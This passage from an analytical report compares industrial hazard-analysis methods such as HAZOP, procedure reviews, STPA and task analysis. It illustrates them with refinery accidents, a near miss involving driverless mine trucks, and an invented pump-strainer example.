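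Automation projects divide the work in a similar way. *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (Foreste, Viacava and colleagues, 2024) covers three software modules for driverless European trains (ATO is automatic train operation). Another group was responsible for the perception module, which gathers data about the train's surroundings. Foreste and colleagues warn that the safety of detecting a danger cannot easily be separated from the safety of reacting to it, but the project analyzed the two separately. Someone would have to combine the results, and Foreste and colleagues did not know whether anyone had planned to.

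Even within one part, a HAZOP looks for deviations. BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), the British edition of an international standard since revised, defines a deviation as a "departure from the design intent". The designer intended the pump to start automatically when the level is low, so an automatic start is not a deviation, even if the housing is open. It would be one if somebody had also written down the intent that the pump must stay off while the housing is open. The team would then ask how the pump could start anyway, and would quickly find that a low level could start it.

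Foreste and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. Their analysis identifies only hazards that arise when a function fails, and they state that the project also needs an analysis that starts from how the railway will operate, to find hazards that examining failed functions would not reveal. They lacked details of how staff would couple and uncouple trains, and how the railway would handle emergencies and communicate with passengers. In both situations, people may have to deal with an automated train at close quarters.

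Some hazards exist only in a mode of operation that the team did not consider. Bridges and Marshall (2016), in *Necessity of Performing Hazard Evaluations (PHAs) of Non-normal Modes of Operation*, give the example of BP's Texas City refinery, where a column overfilled during a start-up in 2005 and the resulting explosion killed 15 people. (PHA, or process hazard analysis, is the industry's general name for these reviews.) Bridges and Marshall say the refinery's HAZOP had concentrated on continuous running. The team decided that a switch for detecting a very high level in the column was not critical, because instruments in neighbouring units would reveal a problem and an operator would see the level on a gauge twice a shift.

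Neither safeguard was reliable during start-up. Operators routinely filled the column above both the switch and the level transmitter's range. They also expected readings in the neighbouring units to fluctuate, so a strange reading there would probably not have alarmed anyone. Bridges and Marshall believe an analysis of the start-up would have identified the switch as critical. They have the benefit of hindsight, but the team's reasons clearly applied only to a plant that was already running.

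The Texas City operator appears in the analysis as a safeguard, but people also appear as causes, often under the heading "operator error". In the early-1990s paper *Addressing Human Errors During Process Hazard Analyses*, Bridges, Lorenzo and Kirkman tell HAZOP leaders always to ask why the operator would make the error. In one of their examples, a team lists "operator error" as a cause of low flow in a pipe. When the leader asks why, the team mentions that operators often step on nearby piping to reach some overhead valves, and can pinch the air line that works the control valve. Here human work disturbs automation without anyone noticing, and an ordinary HAZOP can find the problem if the leader is persistent.

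FMEA is less flexible. Bridges and colleagues suggest that FMEA teams look for hardware failures that mislead an operator, failures that prevent an operator from acting, and failures that an operator causes. This advice would improve many FMEAs, and it would suit accidents like the one near Amsterdam, where a faulty altimeter gave the autothrottle a false reading and eventually misled the crew. But all three involve broken or wrongly set hardware, so they don't cover cases where hardware injures someone while working as designed.

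A team's experience can also work against it. Operators on the HAZOP team may report that they have cleared the strainer fifty times without a problem, but only because the tank has never run low during those few minutes. An FMEA has a similar weakness when the team bases its occurrence scores on past failures, because a newly automated system has hardly any history. HAZOP's guide words are supposed to push people beyond what they remember, but the team still has to think of the causes.

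### How much do these analyses miss?

Bridges and Marshall estimate that the usual analyses of continuous operation find only about 5–10% of the accident scenarios that may occur during start-up, shutdown and maintenance done while the plant is running. They don't show how they arrived at the figure. Bridges is president of Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that sells the remedy they recommend, a step-by-step analysis of procedures. Bridges repeats the estimate in a later conference abstract, *Business Case for PHA of Procedures* (2022), and claims that such an analysis returns more than 1,000 times its cost. Marshall worked for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, but their paper is not OSHA policy.

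The consultancy's figures for the share of scenarios missed are not entirely consistent. Bridges and Clark (2011), in *How to Efficiently Perform the Hazard Evaluation (PHA) Required for Non-Routine Modes*, put it at "perhaps 60 to 80%". Bridges and Marshall give "perhaps 70%" for reviews that ignore non-routine operations, but the 5–10% in the same abstract implies that those reviews miss 90–95%. The two figures could be compatible if 70% were instead an average for the whole industry. Bridges and Marshall think that perhaps 80% of reviews ignore non-routine operations. If those reviews missed 90–95% of the scenarios and all the others missed none, the average would be 72–76%.

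Tew and Bridges (2017) say in *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* that most reviews address less than 10% of these hazards, citing the third edition of a handbook from the Center for Chemical Process Safety. The handbook may not be fully independent either, because Bridges's former employer, the consultancy JBF Associates, wrote the second edition.

Any such percentage also needs a total, and nobody has a complete list of the accidents that could happen at a plant. The consultancy may be comparing what equipment reviews found with what its procedure reviews found later. That would be useful evidence, but the result depends on how reviewers count scenarios. A team that applies several guide words to each of several hundred steps will produce a large number of scenarios, many of which may be minor.

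Accident investigators provide better evidence that reviews neglect non-routine work. CSB's *Tesoro Anacortes Refinery Investigation Report* (2014) examines a heat exchanger rupture that killed seven workers at a refinery in Washington state in April 2010. The refinery periodically took banks of exchangers out of service for cleaning. Workers had to turn large valve wheels by hand to restart them, and the exchangers often leaked during start-up. The team that reviewed hazards in 1996 didn't mention the dangers of this work. A second team, in 2006, recognised that start-up was non-routine but concluded that the existing procedures were adequate. In early 2010, a third team considered a leak from the previous year and decided that unspecified "administrative controls" were effective. Less than two months later, seven people were present for a start-up that the procedure assigned to one outside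 operator.

Those reviews had treated the workers as people carrying out a procedure and had not covered how many of them needed to stand beside the equipment. The CSB suggested that automating most of the start-up would have let the one necessary operator leave the area, so more automation might have made people safer in this case.

Mark George objected to the CSB's account in a public comment, which the CSB published with its responses. He pointed out that the workers were starting one bank of exchangers when the other bank failed, and argued that people would still have died even if Tesoro had kept the number of workers there to a minimum. The rupture was also a failure of damaged steel, not an unmonitored interaction. But neither point explains why successive reviews had paid so little attention to the start-up.

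Investigators reached similar conclusions after other accidents. Tew and Bridges quote the CSB's finding that reviews at a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, where a toxic release killed four people in 2014, did not effectively identify hazards from non-routine operations, such as opening valves between a liquid line and a waste gas vent. After a 2008 explosion at a Bayer plant in West Virginia, the CSB asked the company to review all phases of operation and to examine what would happen if somebody deliberately bypassed a safeguard. Examining deliberate bypasses would have been just as useful at the Californian sterilisation plant, where workers had a password that bypassed the gas washes.

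Investigators look at plants that have had accidents, whose hazard reviews may have been worse than most. Their reports are therefore evidence that some companies neglect non-routine operations, but we can't tell from them what share of the scenarios a typical review finds. The 5–10% figure is best read as an estimate by one experienced consultant with a financial interest in a low number.

### Can a HAZOP of procedures close the gap?

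HAZOP's defenders would say these are faults in how companies use the method. The standard allows the "part" under study to be a step in a sequence of operations instead of a piece of equipment. Bridges and Marshall say that the version for procedures is the oldest form of HAZOP, and that US process safety rules require reviews to cover the hazards of a process, with no exception for non-routine modes.

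They also argue that the work can be done in a reasonable time. After a fatal explosion at a Phillips plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, in 1989, Bridges led a review of the rebuilt plant. The team spent three and a half weeks on about 200 sections of equipment, then two and a half weeks, at 40 hours a week, on about 700 steps in the start-up, shutdown and maintenance procedures. That is roughly eight and a half minutes per step. The team's suggestions included new interlocks and larger relief valves. At ammonia and urea plants in the Gulf, a review of critical procedures produced recommendations that the equipment HAZOP had missed a few days earlier, including a second level transmitter on a reactor. These are the consultancy's own accounts of its work, but a team would plausibly find more problems with a start-up by reviewing the procedure for it.

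In the shortest version of the method, the team asks of every step what would happen if someone left it out or did it wrongly. For the pump, an invented four-step procedure might produce the following:

| Step | Step not performed | Step performed wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check that the pump has stopped | Fitter opens the housing while the pump is running | Fitter looks at the pump next to it |
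| 2. Open the housing | Strainer stays dirty | Fitter opens the wrong pump |
| 3. Take out the basket, clean it and put it back | Debris builds up and blocks the flow | Basket goes back crooked and lets debris through |
| 4. Close the housing | Water sprays out when the pump next starts | Loose lid leaks |

None of these rows describes the accident, in which the fitter does every step correctly. But the team might still prevent it. Bridges and Marshall count a step as "not performed" if the written procedure leaves it out, and in their worked example a team notices that the procedure never mentions closing a bypass valve. A team familiar with lockout could likewise notice that nobody has told the fitter to disconnect the power.

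Discussing step 4 could lead the team to protect the fitter by luck. A team discussing a forgotten lid would have to ask when the pump will next start, and might recommend an interlock on the lid. This would protect the fitter's hand even if the team had thought only about spilt water. A reminder to close the lid would not make the fitter any safer.

Bridges and Marshall advise teams not to analyse steps that begin with words such as "check" or "verify", because these will appear as safeguards against errors in other steps. This rule saves time but could make matters worse. It would remove step 1 from the table and leave it only as a safeguard for step 2, even though a pump that has stopped may still restart.

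The longer set has seven guide words, plus an optional one, "missing". Applied to step 3, it might give:

| Guide word | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Missing | The procedure has no step to lock off the power before the fitter reaches in |
| Skip | Strainer stays dirty |
| Part of | Fitter takes the basket out and forgets to put it back |
| More | Fitter scrubs too hard and tears the mesh |
| Less | Fitter leaves some debris behind |
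| Out of sequence | Fitter reaches in before the pump has stopped |
| As well as | Tank runs low and the controller starts the pump |
| Other than, or reverse | Fitter puts in the wrong basket, or puts it in backwards |

A HAZOP team can find the accident with the guide word "as well as". Bridges and Marshall define it as something that happens, or that the user does, in addition to the specified step "being done correctly". Bridges and colleagues had earlier defined it as an action or operation outside that part of the procedure, performed at the same time, and told teams to choose the worst combination. Under either definition, a HAZOP can find an interaction between two correct actions, so the method is not limited to failures and mistakes.

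However, a team may never apply this guide word to the fitter's task. The shorter set places "as well as" under "step performed wrong", which Bridges and Marshall explain as doing too much or too little, using the wrong component or reversing the order. None of these would prompt a team to think about the controller. They also recommend the longer set only where deviations could have extremely large consequences, and report that companies seldom use it. For simpler or less hazardous procedures, they recommend an open discussion of which mistakes could lead to serious consequences. Clearing a strainer would almost certainly be one of these procedures, and the team would spend its few minutes looking for mistakes.

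An injury to one fitter may not count as a process accident. Many companies have a separate job safety analysis, which lists a worker's tasks and the protection needed against cuts, burns and falls. Bridges and Marshall note that this analysis doesn't usually identify hazards from the process itself. For example, a reviewer could approve opening a steam valve before a feed valve because neither action would hurt the operator, although that order might overheat a reactor. Both teams could miss the hazard at the strainer, because the process team is looking for explosions and the job safety team doesn't know about the automatic restart.

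Even with the longer set, "as well as" only prompts the team to ask what else could happen during a step. The possibilities are practically unlimited, and the team has to know that the controller can start the pump without anyone touching it. A control engineer would know this, but might not be at a meeting about cleaning.

The method also needs a written procedure. Bridges and Marshall want procedures to be at least 90% accurate before the analysis begins. That is reasonable, but much of the work around automation has no fixed steps. A crew tracing a fault decides what to do next from what it has just found. The water-cart driver in Western Australia was just driving along a road. A team could have analysed the control-room procedure for releasing a new road, and by applying the guide word "missing" they might have noticed that nobody had to put up a sign first. But someone would have had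 to choose that procedure for review, and it covered desk work done away from the trucks.

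## How does STPA find them?

An analyst using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from commands. In the invented pump example, the analyst would ask when the command "start the pump" would be dangerous, and one answer is "while someone has a hand in the housing". A HAZOP team can miss this because the designer intended the pump to start automatically, but an STPA analyst asks about the command regardless of what the designer intended.

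### Accidents as a problem of control

STPA is based on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Older methods usually treat an accident as a chain of events. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, moisture gets into a tank, corrosion weakens the metal, and the tank bursts under pressure and throws out fragments. Engineers can break this chain with stronger metal or a barrier around the tank.

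In other accidents, no part fails. Leveson and Thomas describe a Navy pilot who aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile, as the test plan required. An antenna was in the way, so the software fired a live missile from a better position instead. Its designers had programmed it to make such substitutions, but apparently nobody in the test knew that.

In STAMP, this accident happened because nothing enforced a constraint, a condition that must hold for the system to be safe. The constraint was that no live missile should leave the aircraft during a test. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, enforces constraints by giving commands, called control actions. It uses feedback to check their effect, and it chooses commands based on its process model, which is its assumptions about what it controls. The pilot's process model was wrong because the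 trigger didn't always fire the missile the pilot had selected.

A broken part can also leave a constraint unenforced, so STAMP covers component failures too. In fact it covers almost any accident, since one can always name a constraint that nothing enforced. The model is useful only if analysts can find the missing constraints beforehand. STPA has four steps for doing this:

1. Name the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
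2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom, and what feedback comes back.
3. For each control action, work out when it would lead to a hazard.
4. Work out why a controller would act in that way, or why a safe command might not take effect.

### A near miss with two driverless trucks

WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes an event that can illustrate all four steps. A trailer that provided wireless coverage for a mine's driverless trucks failed. Two trucks stopped, and the mine sent two workers to board them and drive them by hand. People at the mine believed none of the driverless trucks in the area could resume on their own, so someone gave instructions to deactivate the vehicles there.

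Some light vehicles nearby had lost their connection, though the two trucks never had, and the haulage system had responded by projecting a "safety bubble" that kept the trucks where they were. The trucks were in "exception mode", which ended as soon as the reason for the stop went away. When someone deactivated the last of the disconnected vehicles, the bubble disappeared. The trucks sounded their horns twice and set off to carry out their last command while the workers were moving to board them. One worker got into the cab and took control, and the other got out of the way as the second truck drove past.

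This event comes close to the definition of an unmonitored interaction. The trailer broke down, but the trucks, the bubble and the horns apparently all worked as designed. Whether anyone had the job of noticing the conflict is less clear. Each truck had lights that showed its mode, but the workers did not observe them. WorkSafe WA doesn't say whether the mine's boarding procedure required them to look. If it did, a safeguard failed. But the lights showed only the truck's current mode, and could not have shown the workers that someone was about to deactivate a vehicle. Nobody seems to have been responsible for preventing the deactivation and the boarding from happening together.

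### Losses and hazards

The losses are whatever the mine's managers, workers and regulators want to avoid, such as injuries, damaged vehicles and lost production. The main hazard is that a truck can drive off by itself while someone is boarding it or standing in its path. Another is that a truck can come too close to a vehicle the system can't locate, which is presumably why the bubble existed.

Leveson and Thomas recommend keeping this list to about seven to ten hazards. They also warn against using the word "unsafe" in it, because "the truck moves unsafely" doesn't specify which movements to prevent.

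The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a constraint, such as "a truck must not be able to drive off by itself while someone is boarding it." Leveson and Thomas also suggest constraints for when a hazard occurs anyway. For example, if a truck does start, anyone nearby must have enough warning to get clear. The horns gave the two workers that warning, and they had little else to protect them once the bubble had gone.

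### The control structure

WorkSafe WA doesn't say who deactivated the last vehicle or what that person could see, so a drawing of this mine's control structure has to include some guesswork. Suppose a control room operator sent the workers out and also deactivated the vehicle.

In a control structure, controllers with more authority are placed higher, commands go down and feedback goes up. The control-room operator would be at the top, with the haulage software and the two workers side by side underneath, and the trucks at the bottom. The operator tells the workers which trucks to recover and tells the software which vehicles are active. The software holds the trucks or sends them on, and receives their positions and modes. The workers can also command a truck, but only from its cab. Until they get into the cab, they depend on what they can see and hear.

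The process models might have been as follows:

| Controller | Control actions | Process model | Actual situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room operator | Send workers to trucks; deactivate vehicles | The trucks are offline and can't restart by themselves | The trucks are online, and only the bubble is holding them |
| Haulage software | Hold or release trucks | No disconnected vehicle remains nearby, so the trucks may proceed | Two people are next to the trucks |
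| Workers | Board a truck and take manual control | The trucks will stay where they are | The trucks will leave when the bubble goes |

WorkSafe WA reports the false belief about the trucks but doesn't say who held it. The other two process models are inferences from what happened.

Leveson and Thomas say that drawing the control structure can by itself make some flaws obvious, such as two controllers that can give conflicting commands with no way to detect the conflict. The drawing shows that flaw here. Both the software and the workers could command the trucks, but no line connects the two. The software had no input from the workers, and the trucks did not detect a person about to board. Only the control-room operator had a link to both the software and the workers. If one person sent out the workers and another deactivated the vehicle, even that link would have depended on the two people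 talking to each other.

The drawing also doesn't usually show physical proximity, according to Leveson and Thomas. It would look the same whether the workers were in an office or halfway up a truck's ladder. This is a serious gap when the hazard is a moving machine, so the analyst has to include people's positions when describing the hazards and in the next step.

Much also depends on who draws the diagram. A network technician might see deactivation as a way to tell the software that a vehicle is out of use, not as a command that could move a truck. Leveson and Thomas argue that such mistakes usually matter little, because an analyst who labels a command as information will still examine it in the fourth step, when looking for missing or wrong information. Their argument is reasonable if the arrow is on the diagram but mislabeled. But if nobody on the team knows that deactivating a light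 vehicle can release a truck, they may not draw the arrow at all, and the later steps might not reveal the omission.

### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which this can happen. A controller may fail to give the command, give it when it is dangerous, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or apply it for too long or too short a time. For the command "deactivate the light vehicle", an analyst might write:

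| Heading | When would this lead to a hazard? |
|---|---|
| Not given | Never directly. The bubble stays in place and the mine loses production. |
| Given | (a) The operator deactivates the vehicle when only its bubble is holding a truck, and someone is boarding that truck. |
| | (b) The operator deactivates the vehicle while it is still on a truck's route with its driver inside. |
| Wrong time or order | The operator deactivates the vehicle after workers have set out for a truck but before anyone has suspended it. |
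| Wrong duration | Not applicable, because deactivation is a single command. |

"Suspended" is another of the trucks' modes. WorkSafe WA contrasts it with exception mode, which it calls unsafe to approach.

Entry (a) is the near miss. The entry under "wrong time or order" describes much the same event, but it also points to a remedy, suspending the truck first. Entry (b) is a different accident that didn't happen that day. The truck's own sensors might still detect the light vehicle, but a truck elsewhere in Western Australia detected a water cart and hit it anyway. An investigator who looked only at what went wrong that day would have less reason to think of entry (b).

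A light vehicle that stays deactivated for too long might also be dangerous, because its driver could come back and drive it among the trucks while the software still lists it as out of use. Following Leveson and Thomas, the analyst would cover this under a separate command, "reactivate the light vehicle", rather than in the last row. The operator could fail to give that command or give it too late.

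An entry stays in the table even if a safeguard exists, because Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to assume the worst case. In (a), the horn sounds before the truck moves, but a worker might not hear it or might not be able to get away.

They also say that the four headings are provably complete. The headings may be, but the contexts are not. An analyst could work through the heading "given" without thinking of someone boarding a truck. A HAZOP team has the same problem with the guide word "as well as". STPA does have an advantage, because every entry must include a context. Leveson and Thomas point out that engineers would never include a command that was always unsafe, so the analyst has to ask when each command would be unsafe.

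The number of contexts doubles with each yes-or-no fact that matters. Suppose five such facts matter for the deactivation: whether the truck is connected, whether it is suspended, whether anyone is near it, whether the light vehicle is on its route, and whether that vehicle has a driver inside. These can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways. Ten such facts would give 1,024 combinations for this one command. Harel (2026), in *STPD*, argues more broadly that the growing complexity of systems made up of many people and machines exposes a fundamental limitation of STPA. Harel is proposing an extension of the method and so has a reason to stress its limits, but the growth in combinations is hard to avoid.

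Leveson and Thomas handle complexity by starting with a few broad commands and adding detail later. This makes the work manageable, but if a command is as broad as "manage vehicles", analysts could miss the deactivation until late in the analysis.

### Loss scenarios and constraints

In the fourth step, the analyst looks for reasons a controller would give an unsafe command. Leveson and Thomas list four kinds: the controller fails, its rules for making decisions are flawed, it receives an unsafe command from another controller, or its process model is wrong.

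For entry (a), the most likely reason is a wrong process model. The operator deactivates the last light vehicle because the trucks seem to be offline, in which case removing the bubble would not affect them. The belief is reasonable because the communications trailer has failed and the trucks have stopped, as they do when they lose their connection. But they also stop for a nearby vehicle that has lost its connection, and a stopped truck may look the same in both cases.

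The scenario must also explain why no feedback corrected the belief. WorkSafe WA lists a lack of understanding or clarity about what the trucks do in their various modes, but this could mean several things. The screen may have shown both kinds of stopped truck in the same way. It may have shown the difference to someone other than the person who gave the instruction. Or that person may have seen the words "exception mode" without knowing that the truck could restart. A better screen would help in the first case, but the person would need training in the last.

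Leveson and Thomas give a similar list of beliefs for a worker who must disconnect the power before maintenance on an aircraft. The worker might leave the power on because they disconnected the wrong component, thought disconnecting was unnecessary, or believed somebody else had already done it. A "disconnect the power" sign would be little help to a worker who thinks the power is already off.

They warn against listing single causes such as "sensor failure", because this reduces the analysis to an FMEA. At the mine, for example, an analyst doing an FMEA of the communications trailer might record that the trucks stop when it fails, which sounds safe. The analyst would find the danger only by considering what people do next.

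Analysts also have to ask why a safe command might not take effect. Suppose the mine requires the operator to suspend a truck remotely before anyone approaches it. In an area with poor coverage, the command might never reach the truck, even though the operator's screen shows it was sent. The workers would then approach a truck that could still drive away. This didn't happen in the near miss, but it could easily happen in the same conditions, because workers go out to recover trucks when communications have failed.

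From these scenarios, the analyst can write constraints for the people and the software:

1. Nobody may deactivate a vehicle whose bubble is holding a truck until that truck is suspended.
2. Nobody may approach a stopped truck until the truck itself confirms that it is suspended, in a way that workers can recognise from a safe distance.
3. A truck must not resume automatically once the mine has sent someone to board it.
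4. The control-room operator must be able to tell why each truck has stopped.

Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a particular device this early, because engineers may then overlook a better one. For example, the mine could satisfy the third constraint with new software or a switch on the outside of the truck. WorkSafe WA also told mines to clearly define the states in which people may approach a truck.

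Writing the scenarios is probably the hardest step to do consistently. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal method, partly because new practitioners "may get stuck" and partly so that reviewers can check for missing scenarios.

### Deciding what to fix first

A single command has produced four constraints, and an analysis of the whole mine might produce hundreds. The managers would have to decide which to deal with first, but STPA does not estimate how likely each scenario is.

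Leveson and Thomas deliberately leave out probabilities. They argue that calculating failure rates means assuming failures are random, which is not true of software or people. They also say that teams on real projects have dismissed hazards as marginal or extremely unlikely when those hazards could realistically occur. In one of their examples, the maker of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

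One bad estimate doesn't show that managers are better off with none. Some useful figures don't require a theory of human error. The mine could count how often its trucks go into exception mode and how often workers approach a truck in that state. If workers do this every week, it deserves attention before something that happens once a year. A team using STPA can rank scenarios by the seriousness of the losses, since STPA links every unsafe control action to a hazard and every hazard to a loss. But at a mine full of heavy trucks, a large share of the scenarios could kill someone, so many would rank equally.

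The two approaches can be combined. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), a thesis, uses STPA to improve the US Department of Defense's risk matrix, whose users can overlook hazards they can't quantify. A mine could similarly use STPA to find its scenarios, then rank them using its own records.

### Could STPA have predicted the near miss?

The truck example works backwards from the near miss, so it does not show that STPA would have foreseen it. The command, the context and the false belief were easy to choose because WorkSafe WA had already described them. A team analysing the mine beforehand would have had to pick deactivation out of many commands, and would have needed someone who knew how the trucks behaved when a bubble disappeared. The example is closer to CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), a related method for investigating accidents after they happen.

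A fairer test would be to give the system to analysts who hadn't heard about the accident. Leveson and Thomas say that in some such cases only the analysts who used STPA found the cause. But they are promoting their own method, and they don't describe the cases in the handbook.

Nathaniel Peper, a master's student at MIT, carried out a study in which a team used STPA on a process that an aircraft factory was still introducing. In the new process, two workers used handheld controls to drive a pair of motorised vehicles through the factory. The vehicles were attached to a large carrier with part of an aircraft on top. One of the unsafe control actions the team identified was a command to drive after someone had started handling parts that would move, which is much like starting the pump while the fitter is clearing the strainer.

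The vehicles had scanners that were supposed to stop them before they hit anything. The team realised that a worker might switch off the scanners to get a job done, and that the next driver would have no way of knowing. If that driver didn't see a person in the way, nothing else would stop the vehicle. The team discussed adding a light or sound to warn drivers that the scanners were off, and motors that would stop when they met resistance.

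In this example, the team found an unmonitored interaction without waiting for an accident. However, they had a clue, because workers elsewhere in the company had already bypassed such scanners. The facilitator knew STPA but was largely unfamiliar with the new process, so the results depended heavily on what the factory's experts knew and thought to mention.

The team of eight took three weeks. It met as a group only twice, for less than three hours each time, and the facilitator otherwise met the experts separately. The work took about 300 hours in total. That seems reasonable for heavy vehicles that move among factory workers, but few companies would spend that long analyzing the task of clearing a strainer.

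### How people come to make unsafe decisions

Researchers have adapted STPA for other purposes. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) mentions versions for cybersecurity and for human and organisational factors, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the method to AI. For unmonitored interactions, the most useful extensions cover how people make decisions and what happens when several controllers act together.

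In basic STPA, the analyst looks for false beliefs but gets little guidance on how people come to hold them. *Engineering for humans* (France, 2017), a master's thesis that Leveson supervised, helps analysts understand why an unsafe action may seem appropriate at the time. *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016), a set of slides from a joint project between MIT and General Motors, sets out the underlying model. It divides a person's process model into beliefs about the state of the process, how it behaves and its environment. The analyst also considers how the person updates these beliefs and chooses what to do.

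The workers at the mine might have thought that the trucks were suspended, which is a mistake about their state. Or they might have known that the trucks were in exception mode but thought that a truck in that mode would stay put until someone restarted it, which is a mistake about behaviour. Brighter mode lights would help only with the mistake about state, because a worker who misunderstood the mode would see the lights and board the truck anyway.

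The workers might also have been wrong about their environment, if nobody had told them that someone was deactivating vehicles. WorkSafe WA suggests that earlier communication problems may have desensitised them to the danger, which would have affected how they updated their beliefs. If trucks had stopped many times before and never moved while someone was boarding, the workers would have had little reason to check the lights. The mine had also sent them to board the trucks, so they would have needed enough doubt to stop doing their job.

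France applied the method to four versions of an automated parking system, with different levels of automation, to compare how the designs would affect safety through the driver's behaviour. A company could make this kind of comparison before choosing a design. In *Engineering for Humans*, France and Thomas (2017) also applied the method to Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, to examine how the pilots controlled the aircraft's pitch when they needed to recover from a stall. Because this study starts from a known accident, it has the same weakness as the truck example.

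### When two safe actions combine

The basic method takes one control action at a time, but the near miss required two: someone deactivated the light vehicle, and the workers went to board the trucks. Assuming that the light vehicle was clear of the trucks' route, the possible combinations are:

| | Nobody boards | Workers board |
|---|---|---|
| **Light vehicle stays active** | The trucks stay still | The workers board trucks that stay still |
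| **Someone deactivates the light vehicle** | The trucks drive off with nobody near them | The trucks drive off while people are boarding |

Only the last combination puts anyone in danger. An analyst who considers only deactivation might conclude that it puts the trucks back to work, and one who considers only boarding might see two people climbing onto parked trucks. Boarding wasn't really safe even with the light vehicle active, since something else could have removed the bubble, but nobody would have been hurt while the bubble was in place.

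The order matters too. If the workers had already taken manual control of both trucks, the deactivation would probably have done no harm.

Kopeikin's doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), extends STPA to look for these combinations. It builds on *Defining collaborative control interactions using systems theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023), which developed a framework for describing how controllers work together. With the extended method, STPA-Teaming, an analyst checks combinations of control actions for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority.

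At the mine, the problem arose in the transfer of control over the trucks from the software to the workers. The workers gained control only when they reached the cab, and until then the software could still move the trucks. There was also a gap, because nobody was responsible for keeping the trucks still while the workers walked up to them. In an ordinary STPA, the analyst could find the same problem by writing "someone is boarding" as the context for deactivation, as in entry (a). With STPA-Teaming, the analyst reaches that context by pairing the commands systematically, so finding the problem depends less on somebody happening to think of it.

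Considering commands together makes the analysis bigger. Two commands that a controller can either give or withhold produce four combinations, and ten produce 1,024, even if their order is ignored. Kopeikin keeps the number down with an algorithm that works at a more abstract level and automates part of the search.

In a case study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying together, Kopeikin found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but a second analysis will often find something new whatever the method, especially if the analyst can read the first. Showing that the extension made the difference would require two similar teams to analyse the same system, one with basic STPA and one with STPA-Teaming.

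Another version, STPA-Coordination, also covers people and machines that act together. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* applies it to missions with several drones at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Observations of the missions had revealed poor communication, confusion about roles, and conflicting aims between human operators and drones. At least two of these problems also occurred at the mine, where wireless coverage had partly failed and the software sent the trucks back to work while workers were trying to take control of them.

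## What do methods that start from people's tasks add?

Unlike STPA, which starts from commands, task-based methods start from the person doing the work. For the strainer, the analyst asks what the fitter is trying to achieve, what they can see and hear, and what they would probably do if the job went badly. Both approaches can identify the hazard of a hand in the housing, but an analyst who watches the work is more likely to learn that everyone clears the strainer with the power on.

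### Breaking a task into goals

Many of these methods build on hierarchical task analysis, which John Annett and Keith Duncan developed at the University of Hull in the 1960s. The analyst watches and interviews people who do the job, names its overall goal, and splits that into smaller goals. A plan states the order of the goals and any conditions for moving on. The analyst stops splitting when more detail would make no difference. For the strainer, the result might be:

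| Goal | What the fitter does |
|---|---|
| 1. Make sure the pump stays off | Looks at the shaft and listens for the motor |
| 2. Reach the strainer | Opens the housing |
| 3. Remove the debris | Takes out the basket, cleans it and puts it back |
| 4. Return the pump to service | Closes the housing |

The first row reveals the problem, because looking and listening can't show that the pump will stay off. In the HAZOP example, this step was just "check that the pump has stopped". An analyst will find the gap only by asking what the check is for, and would miss it by copying the goals from the job sheet.

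Safety-critical task analysis adds a search for errors, usually in tasks where a mistake could cause a serious accident. *Hazard Analysis of Interactive Systems* (Hussey and Atchison, 2000) sets out a method of this kind in which the team describes the task, looks for possible errors, finds ways to reduce them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The description has to cover normal operation, maintenance, and emergencies, including the steps people take to catch their own mistakes.

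The search for errors works like a HAZOP, but the keywords are types of human error, such as omitting a check, doing the right thing to the wrong object, or not obtaining information. The team lists the errors, the hazards they could lead to, and remedies. Hussey and Atchison explain one keyword, "misalignment", as a "synchronisation error between human and machine". A team applying it to step 3 would have to ask what the controller might do while the fitter is cleaning. Hussey and Atchison also discuss mode errors, such as pressing the pump's stop button without realising that automatic mode stays on.

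The method is weaker when people have good reasons for what they do. Hussey and Atchison note that some of the error-based techniques deal well with slips and misapplied rules but have difficulty with decisions that people have to reason out. They also say that deliberate rule-breaking isn't generally a significant source of accidents in the defence services, because personnel are highly trained and disciplined. Few factories could rely on that level of training and discipline. At the Californian sterilisation plant, for example, the workers who bypassed the gas washes had a supervisor's permission and thought the washes were pointless.

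### Seven ways to decide what to do

Strategies analysis for enhancing resilience (SAfER) deals with this problem more directly. According to *Incident Analysis*, a journal article comparing SAfER with traditional methods, the analyst identifies the priorities people must preserve to keep operations safe, and the range of decisions, actions and strategies they might use.

In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues tried SAfER with people from the mining industry. In their version, the team lists the signs that people need to monitor to tell safe operation from unsafe, grouped into plant, people and context. It also suggests how designers could make each sign easier to notice, understand and project into the future.

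In the second part, the team considers seven general strategies:

| Strategy | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Avoidance | Puts the task off, forgets it or doesn't do it |
| Intuition | Responds automatically, without deliberate thought |
| Arbitrary choice | Guesses or panics |
| Imitation | Copies other people, or whatever worked before |
| Cue-based choice | Chooses by what they observe and expect to happen |
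| Compliance | Follows the procedure as written or practised |
| Analytical reasoning | Works out the best way to do the task |

For each strategy, the team writes down what someone might plausibly do in normal and abnormal conditions, and what could happen as a result. It then decides whether the design should promote, prevent or tolerate this behaviour, and suggests improvements.

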